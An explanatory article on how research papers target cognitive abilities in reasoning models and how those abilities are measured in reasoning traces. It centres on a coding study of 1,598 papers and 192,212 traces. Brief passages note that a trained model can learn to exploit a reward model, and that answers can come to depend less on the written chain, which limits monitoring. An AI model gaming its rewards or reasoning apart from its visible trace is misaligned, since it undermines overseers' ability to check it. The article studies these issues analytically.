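# What reasoning-model papers target and what models display in their reasoning traces

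## Reasoning traces and the elements of reasoning

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working, sometimes thousands of words of it, before it gives an answer. This written working is called a reasoning trace. Researchers who build or test such models usually have particular abilities in mind, such as checking a step or working backwards from a goal, but these are not always the abilities that other researchers find in the traces. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) coded 1,598 papers on language-model reasoning. Context awareness, the ability to perceive and respond to one's circumstances, including the other people in them, was a deliberate design target in 58% of the papers, more than any other ability on their list. Yet it was among the rarest abilities in the traces of every model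 they examined.

Priyanka Kargupta of the University of Illinois and Shuyue Stella Li of the University of Washington led that study, with ten co-authors, including the Princeton cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths. The November 2025 version compared model traces with 54 think-aloud traces, which are transcripts of people speaking their thoughts while they solve a problem. The November 2026 version has 1,346 such transcripts from 236 people, along with model traces, all on the same 30 problems written for the study. It also revises parts of the analysis, so figures quoted from the 2025 version may no longer hold. The main collection has 192,212 model traces. Sixteen text models each worked through 10,597 problems, one audio model supplied 4,660 traces, and the remaining 18,000 came from a curated dataset of image problems. The text models were all released in 2025 and are open-weight, meaning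 that anyone can download them.

### Training on answers a program can check

Ordinary language models answer many problems better when asked to think step by step, and researchers call this step-by-step text a chain of thought. Training makes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 produce a long chain without being asked. *Think Less, Locally* (2026), a paper on shortening traces, describes the chain as a series of hypotheses, calculations, revisions and verifications, usually separated from the final answer by a pair of special tags. The tone is often conversational, and Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, remark on how often phrases like "wait", "let me check" and "maybe not" occur.

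Much of this behaviour comes from reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which are rewards a program can compute. For example, a program can check whether a maths answer matches the known result or whether a code patch passes its tests. The model attempts a problem, the program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from this kind of training, summarises the idea as "check the destination, skip the path", meaning that the program scores the result and not the reasoning that led to it.

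DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has documented one case in detail. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a first model, R1-Zero, which they trained without giving it any worked reasoning to copy. According to the company's longer report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned an accuracy reward if its final answer was right and a format reward if it placed its working between the thinking tags. The algorithm then compared each attempt with the rest of its group. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, its "advantage" is

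$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, then, ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes attempts like the right ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so an attempt that reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel gets the same +1.7 as a sound derivation.

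*VeriGate* (2026) contrasts outcome rewards like DeepSeek's with process rewards, which rate each intermediate step as the model writes it, and discusses combining the two. Process rewards give more information about where an attempt went wrong, but they usually come from a second trained model. That model's ratings can be biased, and the model being trained can learn to exploit them. DeepSeek kept such reward models out of its training on reasoning tasks for that reason, and because they add cost and complexity.

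R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its traces grew longer and began to include verification, reflection and attempts at alternative approaches, though training did not specifically reward any of these. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in the traces.

This account fits R1-Zero better than R1. DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of examples of what it calls a "human-aligned thinking process". It also rewarded R1 for keeping the trace in one language and used a safety model to score the reasoning together with the answer. People therefore had some influence on how R1's traces read. Six of the sixteen text models in the central study are smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 by training them on its outputs. When one of them writes "let me check", it may simply have learned the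 phrase from R1.

Neither a reward that depends only on the answer nor a benchmark score shows what kind of working the training has produced. Kargupta and colleagues argue that current evaluation cannot tell reasoning from memorisation, and they point to models that solve hard problems but fail on trivial variants. The trace is the obvious other place to look, and DeepSeek required the thinking tags partly to make later analysis easier. Traces also matter for safety. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, note that a written chain may let people monitor how a model reaches its answers, if the answers depend on the chain.

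### Twenty-eight elements in four groups

Earlier studies of what reasoning traces contain used short lists of elements that barely overlapped. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) looked for verification, subgoal setting, backtracking and backward chaining, while Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for logical coherence, compositionality and productivity. A model could do well on one list and badly on the other, with no way to tell how the two results were related. Kargupta and colleagues drew a longer list from the cognitive science of human reasoning, with 28 components that they call cognitive elements.

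They ordered the list with a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who in 1982 proposed three levels for describing any information-processing system. The computational level specifies what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level specifies the representations it uses and the procedures that work on them. The implementation level, which the study sets aside, concerns the physical machinery, neurons or silicon. In 2015, Griffiths and colleagues proposed another level between the first two, concerning the procedures a reasoner should use when time and effort are limited. The introduction to the 2025 version names only the computational and algorithmic levels as its focus. The 2026 version also uses the intermediate level, which it calls resource-rational.

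| Group | Level | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning invariants | Computational | Logical coherence, compositionality, productivity, conceptual processing |
| Meta-cognitive controls | Resource-rational | Self-awareness, context awareness, strategy selection, goal management, evaluation |
| Reasoning representations | Algorithmic | Sequential, hierarchical, network, ordinal, causal, temporal and spatial organization |
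| Reasoning operations | Algorithmic | Context alignment, knowledge alignment, verification, selective attention, adaptive detail management, decomposition and integration, representational restructuring, pattern recognition, abstraction, forward chaining, backward chaining, backtracking |

The levels also let the study draw on theories that seem to conflict, because much of the conflict disappears once each theory is applied to a separate question. Jerry Fodor's language-of-thought hypothesis (1975), which holds that thinking combines simple concepts by rule, concerns the properties that any adequate reasoner must have. The theory of mental models, which holds that people reason by building small simulations of a situation, concerns how they carry out the reasoning. Dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast intuition from slow, effortful deliberation, concerns when deliberation starts.

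The study's running example is a child building a spaceship out of LEGO. The invariants are properties the child's reasoning must have to be valid. *Logical coherence* rules out believing both that a wing design is stable and that it will collapse. *Compositionality* means that the meaning of a complex idea follows from its parts and how they combine, so a child who knows "red", "cockpit" and "transparent dome" can understand a red cockpit with a transparent dome. *Productivity* is the ability to build a plane or a castle on the same principles without new instruction.

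Meta-cognitive controls select and monitor the reasoning. With *self-awareness*, the child asks whether they know what a spaceship looks like and whether they are good at building one. With *context awareness*, the child recognizes whether they are building alone for fun, with a friend who has ideas of their own, or against the clock with few bricks. The child uses these judgements in *strategy selection* (plan the whole ship first, or start and see) and *goal management*, as when they spot a clear brick that would make a good windshield and stop building the wings to fit it. Context awareness differs from *context alignment*, an operation further down the list, which means choosing a form of organization that suits the problem, such as a timeline for a historical question. A reasoner can do that without considering its own situation.

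Representations are the forms in which the child organizes knowledge. *Hierarchical organization* divides the ship into body, wings and cockpit. *Causal organization* links weak support under a wing to the wing's collapse. Sequential and temporal organization are harder to distinguish. In the 2026 version, *sequential organization* concerns the order of the reasoning steps. *Temporal organization* concerns before-and-after relations among events in the problem, such as a loose wing falling off once the ship tilts. The 2025 version illustrated temporal organization with the child attaching the wings before the cockpit, which is closer to an order of steps.

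Operations build and change these representations. *Decomposition and integration*, which the study traces to Newell, Shaw and Simon's problem-solving program of 1959, splits a problem into parts and combines the partial solutions. *Backward chaining* starts from the finished ship and works back to what must be in place for it to hold. *Backtracking* returns to an earlier decision when a wing design fails. Controls act on these operations rather than directly on the problem. For example, dividing the ship into three parts is decomposition, but deciding to build the wings first is goal management, which is a control.

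Some of these elements are much easier to find in a text than others. A reader can point to the words that show backtracking. Logical coherence is a property of a whole passage, and a coder has to judge it by the absence of contradictions. Conceptual processing is harder still to identify. The 2025 version defined it as operating over abstract representations "before linguistic expression", which no written trace could show directly. The 2026 version requires reasoning over abstract concepts beyond the surface wording of the problem, which a reader may be able to recognise.

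Chen and colleagues divide traces differently, sorting their paragraphs into seventeen categories under five headings: analysis, inference, judgment, suggestion and reflection. They do not present this as the only correct way to divide machine reasoning, and they use human thought as a source of "descriptive templates" for the text, without making claims about the mechanism behind it. The 28 elements are likewise best read as one possible way to describe the text, not as an account of the mechanism.

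### Verification and evaluation

Two of the elements, *verification* and *evaluation*, sound like synonyms, and verification also belongs to a subgroup of operations called "representation evaluation". Verification is an operation for checking whether a particular step or conclusion is correct, as when the child tests whether two pieces connect. Evaluation is a meta-cognitive control for judging whether the reasoning as a whole is on track. For the child, this means judging whether the ship is coming together as intended, whether this way of building is too slow, and whether to change the plan. The study takes verification from John Flavell's work on metacognition (1979) and evaluation from Fleming and Daw's work on how people judge their own performance (2017).

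A model can verify its steps without evaluating its approach, or evaluate its approach without verifying its steps. For example, a model trying to prove a statement case by case, when there are infinitely many cases, may recheck every case it has worked through and find no mistake, without noticing that the method can never finish. If it instead stops after the fifth case and remarks that this is getting nowhere, it has evaluated its approach, even if it never rechecked a calculation. Chen and colleagues use one category, self-monitoring, for both reviewing the reasoning so far and checking it for errors, and a separate category for changes of strategy. A count of "self-checking" from their scheme therefore can't be converted into a count of verification or of evaluation in the scheme that separates the two.

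### Intention, display and computation

Saying that a model "does verification" can mean that a research team designed the model to verify, that its trace contains passages a reader would call verification, or that its internal computation includes a check that affects the answer.

R1-Zero's traces displayed verification and reflection, even though its designers rewarded correct answers and tidy formatting and deliberately put no constraint on how the model reasoned. Context awareness shows the opposite pattern, since many papers target it but few traces display it. The researchers gathered the 1,598 papers by keyword search, and most of them have nothing to do with building the sixteen text models. The comparison is therefore between what a research field pays attention to and what a group of models writes, and a gap does not mean that the models fell short of their makers' plans.

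A trace can also differ from the computation that produced the answer. It may leave out work that the model did, much as people who think aloud tend to skip the steps they have practised most. It may also contain a check that had no effect on the answer, and Yu and colleagues found tasks on which training raised accuracy while the answer came to depend less on the trace. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, points out that letting a model write a longer trace simultaneously changes the visible text, the path of its hidden states (the internal numerical values that carry intermediate results) and the amount of computation it performs. Any of the three could explain a better answer. Wang thinks researchers should study the hidden states by default, except when a task requires explicit steps, for instance by passing them to an external solver, because the visible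 text can then be a working part of the reasoning.

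## What papers set out to target, and how that is counted

Research teams usually state their aims in their papers, so there is a clearer public record of their intentions than of hidden states. Counting aims across a whole field is harder because someone has to decide which papers belong to it and what a paper must do to count as aiming at, say, verification. Both decisions can change the percentages substantially.

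### What makes an element a target

A research target is a cognitive element that researchers deliberately design for, train or evaluate. Kargupta and colleagues use much the same test in the 2026 version of their study. They code an element as present in a paper if it is "a deliberate and significant design decision", such as in a model's architecture or an evaluation's objectives. They code it as partially present if the design takes it into account, such as in a dataset's structure or the style of its worked examples, without making it the main focus. Otherwise, they code it as absent.

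Many papers mention an ability only to motivate something else. A paper that presents a cheaper way to run a model might remark in its introduction that people check their own work, but verification is not its target. For *LLLMs*, a survey of research on the limitations of language models, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) rated abstracts from 0 to 5 and reserved one level for those that mention a limitation only briefly, for example to justify a new method. Of the 64,110 abstracts that passed their keyword filter, 38.6% received that rating, while 22.9% discussed a limitation in more depth. Counting every mention would have classed about 61% of the papers as limitations research. Brief mention and moderate discussion were among the levels that human and model raters often confused.

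The coding of training data can depend on why the team chose it. Suppose a team trains a model on textbook solutions that happen to end with a check. The data encourages verification, so that element is partially present. If the team picked the solutions because of the checks, verification is a target. The two datasets could be identical, so a coder can tell the cases apart only if the paper explains why the team chose the solutions.

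A paper targets a behaviour if it sets out to evaluate it, even if nobody trains a model on it. For example, a benchmark that scores how well models backtrack targets backtracking. A behaviour that researchers only notice afterwards does not count as a target. DeepSeek's team found verification in R1-Zero's traces, but the training did not target it. A coder could easily count it as a target because the paper discusses it.

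Technical vocabulary can also mislead a coder. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, sorted papers on language models into 14 domains of ability. Their codebook has special rules for words such as "attention" and "memory", which in machine learning also name parts of a model. Several of the 28 elements can cause the same confusion, including selective attention and context alignment. In machine learning, "context" often means the text a model can take in at once, and "alignment" usually means getting a model to do what people want.

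### Choosing and coding the 1,598 papers

Kargupta and colleagues found their papers by searching titles and abstracts on the preprint server arXiv. For general phrases such as "LLM reasoning", "LLM cognitive behaviors" and "LLM thinking", they kept only the top ten papers per phrase to limit irrelevant results. They then searched for "LLM" together with each element's name and took 100 papers per element.

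Most of the pool therefore comes from the element queries, since the three general phrases the researchers name supply at most 30 papers, less than 2% of the total. The 28 element queries could have supplied 2,800, so many papers probably came up under more than one query, or some queries returned fewer than 100. The pool also doesn't show how widely each element is studied, because the fixed quota gives an element with thousands of papers the same 100 places as one that hardly anyone studies. In the 2026 version, the researchers added a warning that their percentages describe this pool and "are not a representative sample of the field".

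Two people and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, first coded a subset of the papers. The researchers revised GPT-4.1's instructions in response to the human coders' feedback, then had the model code the full set alone. They needed a model because coding 28 elements per paper required 44,744 judgements. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (2025), a survey of how human–computer interaction research treats the reasoning of language models, covers 258 papers, which two researchers coded by hand.

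### The shares, and what the queries contribute

The second column of the table gives the shares in the 2026 version. The last two columns are not from the study. The first of these converts each share into an approximate number of papers. The other shows what share of the rest of the pool would target the element if all 100 papers from the element's own query did.

| Element | Share of the pool | Papers (approx.) | Share outside its own query |
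|---|---|---|---|
| Context awareness | 58% | 927 | 55% |
| Verification | 54% | 863 | 51% |
| Decomposition and integration | 52% | 831 | 49% |
| Conceptual processing | 49% | 783 | 46% |
| Knowledge alignment | 48% | 767 | 45% |
| Sequential organization | 46% | 735 | 42% |
| Goal management | 24% | 384 | 19% |
| Temporal organization | 22% | 352 | 17% |
| Self-awareness | 13% | 208 | 7% |
| Causal organization | 12% | 192 | 6% |
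| Spatial organization | 10% | 160 | 4% |
| Backward chaining | 9% | 144 | 3% |

It is not entirely clear which papers these shares include. Kargupta and colleagues describe them in the text as papers in which the element is present, which would mean that every one deliberately targets it, but their chart caption describes the same figures as "present or partially present". The 58% for context awareness is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of papers that deliberately target it.

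A single query's 100 papers make up 6.3% of the pool, which can change the figure for backward chaining far more than the one for context awareness. Across the pool, 144 papers, or 9%, target backward chaining. If all 100 papers from the backward-chaining query do, then only 44 of the other 1,498 do, or about 3%. If none of the 100 do, the share among the other papers is closer to 10%. The 9% may therefore largely reflect the decision to search for backward chaining. By the same reasoning, the share of papers targeting self-awareness outside its own query is somewhere between 7% and 14%.

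The gap between the top six elements and the rest is much harder to explain this way. Even under the assumptions that shrink the gap most, sequential organization stays at 42%, while goal management reaches at most 26%. However, this calculation accounts only for an element's own query. Papers from the other 27 queries also count, and some elements closely resemble others on the list. A search for "LLM context alignment" may well return papers that also count towards context awareness, whereas no other element is obviously similar to spatial organization.

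Some elements are also easier to satisfy than others. A paper on an assistant that adapts to its user could count as targeting context awareness, and so could one on an agent that reacts to a changing website. Backward chaining is a specific procedure, so few papers could qualify for it by accident.

### How reliable one coder is

Kargupta and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.593 for the subset that all three raters coded, and call the agreement moderate. An intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the things rated rather than disagreement between raters. The reported figure is an ICC3k, which gives the reliability of the raters' average score. That average is more reliable than any one rater's score because some individual errors cancel.

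The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in the theory of testing, relates the two. If $r$ is the reliability of one rater and $R_k$ that of the average of $k$ equally good raters, then

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{R_k}{k-(k-1)R_k} = \frac{0.593}{3-2\times 0.593} \approx 0.33$$

This calculation, which is also not in the study, suggests that only about a third of the variation in one rater's labels reflects differences that the raters agree on. The published percentages come from the labels of one rater, GPT-4.1.

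The 0.33 is an estimate for a typical rater, and GPT-4.1 may have been better or worse than the two people. The revised instructions may also have improved its coding, but this is hard to tell because both versions of the study report 0.593 even though most of the percentages changed between them.

A model can do considerably better than this on an easier task. Kostikova and colleagues had raters give each abstract a single score for how far it discussed limitations, which is much simpler than judging a paper on 28 elements. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Over three rounds of discussion and revised guidelines, agreement between the human raters rose from 0.62 to 0.75. The best of the three models, Llama-3.1-70B, then reached 0.74 against the humans. This kind of kappa compares pairs of individual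 raters, so 0.74 should be compared with 0.33, not 0.593.

Unreliable labels affect a percentage less than they affect the result for any one paper, provided that the coder misses about as many targets as it wrongly credits. That balance is unlikely for a rare element. Suppose that 4% of papers really target backward chaining, and that the coder finds all of them but also wrongly credits 5% of the remaining papers. The reported share would be almost 9%, and more than half of the papers counted would be mistakes. Kostikova and colleagues found that their model overestimated how much an abstract discussed limitations more often than it underestimated it, which gives some reason to expect errors in this direction. Differences of a few points, such as 13% for self-awareness and 10% for spatial organization, are too small to interpret. The difference between 54% for verification and 9% for backward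 chaining is probably real, at least within this pool.

### The 2025 figures

In the 2025 version, Kargupta and colleagues labelled elements as explicitly targeted, implicitly encouraged or not incorporated, and most of the shares were higher than they are now. Context awareness was at 70%, decomposition and integration at 60%, knowledge alignment at 56%, sequential organization at 54% (55% in another passage) and self-awareness at 16%. The shares for temporal organization (22%) and spatial organization (10%) have not changed. A stricter rule for what counts as a target could explain the decreases, but it should have lowered these two shares as well.

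These seven elements are in the same order in both versions, but the order of the whole list is less stable. Verification is second in the 2026 version, whereas in 2025 the researchers named context awareness, decomposition and knowledge alignment as the dominant elements. Pattern recognition, at 51% in 2025, is not among the six most common elements in 2026, the lowest of which is at 46%. In both versions, context awareness is first, and self-awareness, temporal organization and spatial organization are far below the commonly targeted elements. Both versions describe the same searches and the same number of papers, so their agreement is evidence about the coding but adds none about the field.

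### Other surveys of what papers study

Fang and colleagues avoided quotas by starting from whole conferences. They screened 31,505 papers published between 2023 and 2025 at four large venues for AI and language research (ACL, AAAI, ICML and NeurIPS) and found 15,934 that focused on language models. Several models coded these papers, using a set procedure to settle disagreements, and the codebook separated abilities that a paper studies directly from those that appear only in passing. Of these papers, 21.3% studied reasoning directly, just behind the 22.3% that studied the understanding of meaning in language. Another 13.5% of papers were coded for planning and decision-making, and six of the 14 domains appeared in fewer than 2%.

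The survey treats reasoning as one domain and metacognition as another, so its percentages cannot replace those for the 28 elements. It does help interpret the surprisingly high figure of 58% for context awareness. Two of its domains are theory of mind, which means working out what others believe or want, and social reasoning and interaction. Fang and colleagues found both domains in 62 papers, about 31 times as many as chance would predict. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of papers in the two domains, chance predicts $n_1 n_2 / 15{,}934$ joint papers, so $n_1 n_2$ must be about 32,000. The rarer domain therefore appears in at most about 180 papers, roughly 1% of the total. Since at least one of these two domains gets so little direct study, most of the 58% probably concerns other kinds of context, such as a user's request or the state of a piece of software.

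Even when many papers target a domain, they may cover only part of it. In 10 of the 14 domains, a single subskill appeared in at least 90% of the domain's papers, though this may be partly because the survey defined those subskills broadly.

A topic's measured share of papers can depend as much on how a survey selects and groups them as on what they study. Kostikova and colleagues grouped papers on limitations by topic in two ways. When each paper could belong to only one topic, reasoning accounted for 36.4% of papers from ACL and similar conferences and 10.9% of those on arXiv. When the same papers could belong to several topics, the figures were 26.3% and 13.2%. The change of method moved the conference figure by about ten points, nearly as much as context awareness fell between the two versions of the central study. Under either method, reasoning's share on arXiv was about half its conference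 share or less.

Search terms have a similar influence. The searches behind *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of reasoning methods, combined general terms with phrases like "equation solving by LLMs" and "program synthesis with LLMs". Such phrases find papers by task, so a survey that uses them will tend to have categories for mathematics and code rather than for self-awareness or goal management.

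Surveys of benchmarks cover only part of what papers target, because they leave out training. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks, mainly to examine construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Fang and colleagues report that reasoning made up 18.5% of the abilities those benchmarks were designed to evaluate. That is close to the 21.3% in their own survey, although the 21.3% is a share of papers rather than of abilities.

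Work on benchmarks gives some support to the low figure for self-awareness. In *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), Mineault, Griffiths and Escola sorted the tests that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published with their late-2025 models Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2, and found that the tests substantially underrepresented a group of abilities that includes metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind framework for testing cognitive abilities, also lists metacognition among the areas with large gaps in benchmark coverage. Metacognition is broader than self-awareness, and the evidence is not wholly independent, because Thomas Griffiths co-wrote both *Cognitive Dark Matter* and the study of the 1,598 papers.

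## How reasoning behaviour is measured in a trace

Unlike a paper, a trace comes with no statement of aims, so a researcher who wants to know how often a model verifies its work must choose something to count, such as words, steps or whole traces, and a rule for what qualifies. These choices can change the result even for a few lines of text. Suppose a model has to work out how many handshakes take place if 12 guests all shake hands with each other once, and it writes this (invented) passage:

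> Each of the 12 guests shakes hands with 11 others, so there are 12 × 11 = 132 handshakes. Wait, that counts every handshake twice, so it should be 66. With 3 guests, the same method gives 3 × 2 ÷ 2 = 3, and there are indeed 3 pairs: AB, AC and BC. Wait, they want the answer in words, so it's sixty-six.

Most people would find two checks here. The first identifies that every handshake was counted twice, and the second tests the corrected method on a smaller party.

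### Keywords and whole-trace judgements

The easiest method is to count phrases that tend to accompany a behaviour, such as "wait" or "let me check". A program can do this for millions of traces, and everyone who uses the same list gets the same number. In the handshake passage it finds "wait" twice, which matches the number of checks only by coincidence, because the second "wait" is about formatting and the test on three guests contains no keyword. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses sentences instead of words because the same word can serve different purposes in different places.

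Counting words can also make a change of phrasing look like a change of strategy. When counting the pairs among 12 guests, one trace might say "multiply 12 by 11 and halve it", and another "every guest has eleven partners, but dividing by two removes the duplicates". They share few words but use the same strategy. A trace that adds 11 + 10 + 9 and so on down to 1 uses a different one. Kargupta and colleagues see a similar problem in existing measures of how varied a model's reasoning is. These measures work on tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and depend heavily on how researchers convert the text into numbers. Evidence from child development suggests that a variety of strategies is what helps a reasoner discover better ones.

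A second language model can instead read the whole trace and judge whether a behaviour is present. This model judge could recognise the test on three guests without needing a keyword. But it gives the trace a single score for verification, whether the trace contains one check or fifty. The score can also combine how clear a behaviour is with how persistent it is. Under the guideline for abstraction that Kargupta and colleagues print in the 2025 version of their study, a trace scores 1 if it generalises occasionally, and 2 only if it generalises throughout and applies principles across different domains. A trace that states one excellent general principle and then stops generalising would therefore probably score 1.

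### Labelling each step

To measure how often a behaviour occurs, researchers can split a trace into steps and label each one. Zhang and colleagues split traces at line breaks and had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, label each step as reflection (re-examining earlier steps), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other. The handshake passage has no line breaks, so it would count as one step with one label. Split into sentences, it would have four steps, two of them reflection. A model that starts new lines more often can therefore appear to reflect more often.

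*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) uses Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to divide each trace into steps and assign each step a level from Bloom's taxonomy. The taxonomy, which comes from education, sorts thinking into six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analyzing, evaluating and creating. The researchers chose not to split traces by sentence because one act of thinking can run over several sentences, and they accepted that the steps would be less uniform. The handshake passage could reasonably be coded as applying, evaluating, evaluating and understanding, so 50% of its steps would be evaluating.

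Bloom's scheme counts both checking and critiquing as evaluating, so it does not separate verifying a step from evaluating the whole approach. It also counts both repeating the question and recalling a theorem as remembering, whereas Schoenfeld's episode theory, a scheme from research on mathematical problem solving, calls the first reading and the second analysing. These differences make percentages from different schemes hard to compare, but comparisons between models within one scheme are easier to interpret. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues found that evaluating made up 18.6% of the steps in DeepSeek-R1's maths traces and 9.3% for an eight-billion-parameter model distilled from it.

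To test the model's labels, two people independently labelled 1,633 steps from 100 traces. Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.893 between the two people, and 0.917 and 0.913 between each of them and the model. These figures are high, but one of the two people was an author and the authors had trained the other. The researchers did not measure agreement about where steps begin and end, though one of them looked over the divisions in 50 samples.

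### Discourse graphs

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turns each trace into a graph, which, unlike a list of labelled steps, shows which earlier step a check is about. Each node is a step, usually a sentence but sometimes part of one, and has one of eight types, such as reasoning, planning, reflection or assumption. Arrows run from earlier nodes to later ones and have 14 types. For example, an "infer" arrow links a premise to its result, an "attack" arrow links a statement to a later one that contradicts or corrects it, and a "support" arrow links two independent routes to the same statement.

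In the handshake passage, an attack arrow would run from 132 to 66, and a support arrow would probably link the formula's answer for three guests to the list of pairs. There would be no "verify" arrow, because that type leads from a statement to a planning step that starts a check, such as "let me double-check this", and the passage has no such step. A researcher who counted verify arrows would therefore find no checks, while a keyword count finds two. To find the checks in the graph, the researcher would have to look for the right combination of nodes and arrows.

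The size of the units a scheme labels affects what researchers can find in longer traces. Earlier work often concentrated on global verification, in which a model reaches an answer and then rechecks the solution. Lee and colleagues also looked for local verification, in which the model questions a step and corrects it within the next few steps. They found 19.1 local and 6.1 global verifications per trace. A scheme whose smallest unit is a paragraph would miss many of the local ones.

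Four of the researchers coded 31 traces by hand, with two people on each trace. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. It was 0.885 for the types of node and 0.919 for the arrows, including whether there should be an arrow at all. A common disagreement was over sentences like "we can use the midpoint formula to find the coordinates of X", which one person coded as reasoning and the other as planning. As in the study using Bloom's taxonomy, the coders were given traces already divided into steps, so these figures don't measure agreement on how to divide them.

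The researchers then had models code 1,260 more traces. Against the hand-coded set, the best models reached an F1 score of 0.865 for nodes but only 0.646 for arrows. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's labels that are right and the share of the correct labels that it finds. When the researchers instead corrected 30 of the automatic codings and compared the originals with the corrected versions, the scores were 0.909 for nodes and 0.869 for arrows. The true accuracy for arrows may lie between 0.646 and 0.869. A person who edits an existing graph is likely to leave doubtful arrows in place, which raises the score, while a person who starts from nothing may draw an equally defensible graph that the model fails to match, which lowers it.

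### Behaviours found in activations

All of these methods start with a list of behaviours that somebody has written. Zhang and colleagues tried to find behaviours without one. They gave 500 maths problems to a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and recorded its activations, the numerical values inside the network, at the end of each step. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a dictionary of 2,048 directions. If $h$ is an activation, $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt version and $z$ lists how strongly each direction contributes, the training aims to minimise

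$$\|\hat{h}-h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_0$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation. The second penalises the number of directions in use, weighted by $\lambda$, which pushes the network to use only a few. Ideally, each direction will correspond to a single behaviour. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method recovers the true directions, apart from their order and scale, under assumptions that include every activation being a combination of a few fairly distinct directions. Because the proof assumes this, it cannot establish that models represent their reasoning in this way.

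The directions come without names, so the researchers used GPT-5's labels to interpret them. The directions most active during reflection lay close together, as did those for backtracking, although the two groups partly overlapped. The researchers also amplified or suppressed the reflection directions while the model worked on problems from the 2025 AIME. The number of reflection steps fell from its usual 90.5 to 58.6 with the strongest suppression and rose to 166.9 with the strongest amplification. This is good evidence that the directions are connected to reflection, but the researchers still needed labels on the text to measure the effect.

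In principle, this approach could find behaviours that no existing list contains. But the researchers found their main example, confidence, by searching for directions that made the model's next-token predictions less uncertain, so they had already decided what to look for. The approach also requires access to a model's internals, so a researcher could apply it to the handshake passage only after running the text through a model.

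### Scoring the elements in 192,212 traces

Kargupta and colleagues combine a whole-trace score with span annotation, in which the coder marks the exact stretch of text where an element appears. Spans can overlap, so the second sentence of the handshake passage can count as both verification and backtracking, whereas a coder who gives each step one label has to choose between them. The coder is GPT-4.1, which receives a definition of each element, signs to look for, scoring rules and worked examples. It returns the start and end positions of the spans and a presence score of 0 (absent), 1 (partially present) or 2 (present). With 28 elements and 192,212 traces, that makes about 5.4 million scores.

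The researchers developed these instructions on pilot transcripts of 18 people thinking aloud. Two people scored every transcript, and the researchers kept the lower of the two scores, which makes the reference scores conservative. If each scorer independently gives a 2 to 80% of the transcripts that deserve one, only 64% of those transcripts receive a 2 as their reference score. The same two people then reviewed GPT-4.1's output over several rounds while the researchers revised the instructions.

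The study doesn't report how well GPT-4.1's final trace scores agree with human scores. Its reported reliability of 0.593 is for the coding of papers. Lee and Zoumpoulidi and their colleagues found high agreement, which shows that people can label traces consistently. Their results can't replace the missing figure, because their schemes are different and several of the 28 elements are harder to identify than a calculation or a plan. In the 2025 version, GPT-4.1 also ran with some randomness (a temperature of 0.6), so a second run might have scored some traces differently.

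Researchers can summarise the scores using an element's average presence score or its allocation, which is its share of the total score in the trace. If verification scores 2 and the 28 scores add up to 20, its allocation is 10%. If five elements that scored 0 had scored 2 instead, the total would be 30 and verification's allocation would fall to 6.7%, although the trace would contain just as much verification.

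Presence and allocation can move in opposite directions. On the 30 problems that both people and models solved, the presence score for logical coherence is 0.17 higher in correct model traces than in incorrect ones, but its allocation is 1.06 percentage points lower because the scores for other elements rise even more. In human traces, the presence score for self-awareness is only 0.06 lower in correct traces than in incorrect ones, but its allocation is 4.5 percentage points lower. Allocation alone could therefore suggest that people who fail spend much more of their time thinking about their own limits, when it is at least as likely that they do less of everything else.

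### Correcting for length

Longer traces have more room for every element. On the shared problems, the median model trace has 475 words and the median human one 326. The rank correlation between a trace's length and its total presence score is 0.76 for models and 0.64 for people. To make the scores comparable, Kargupta and colleagues multiply each one by a factor that depends on the length of the trace:

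$$s' = s \times \frac{\log 368}{\log w}$$

Here $s$ is the original score, $w$ is the number of words in the trace, and 368 is the median length of all the human and model traces on these problems. The base of the logarithm makes no difference, because it cancels. The study prints a human trace of 285 words next to a model trace of 744 words. If an element scores 2 in both, the corrected scores are

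$$2 \times \frac{5.908}{5.652} \approx 2.09 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 \times \frac{5.908}{6.612} \approx 1.79$$

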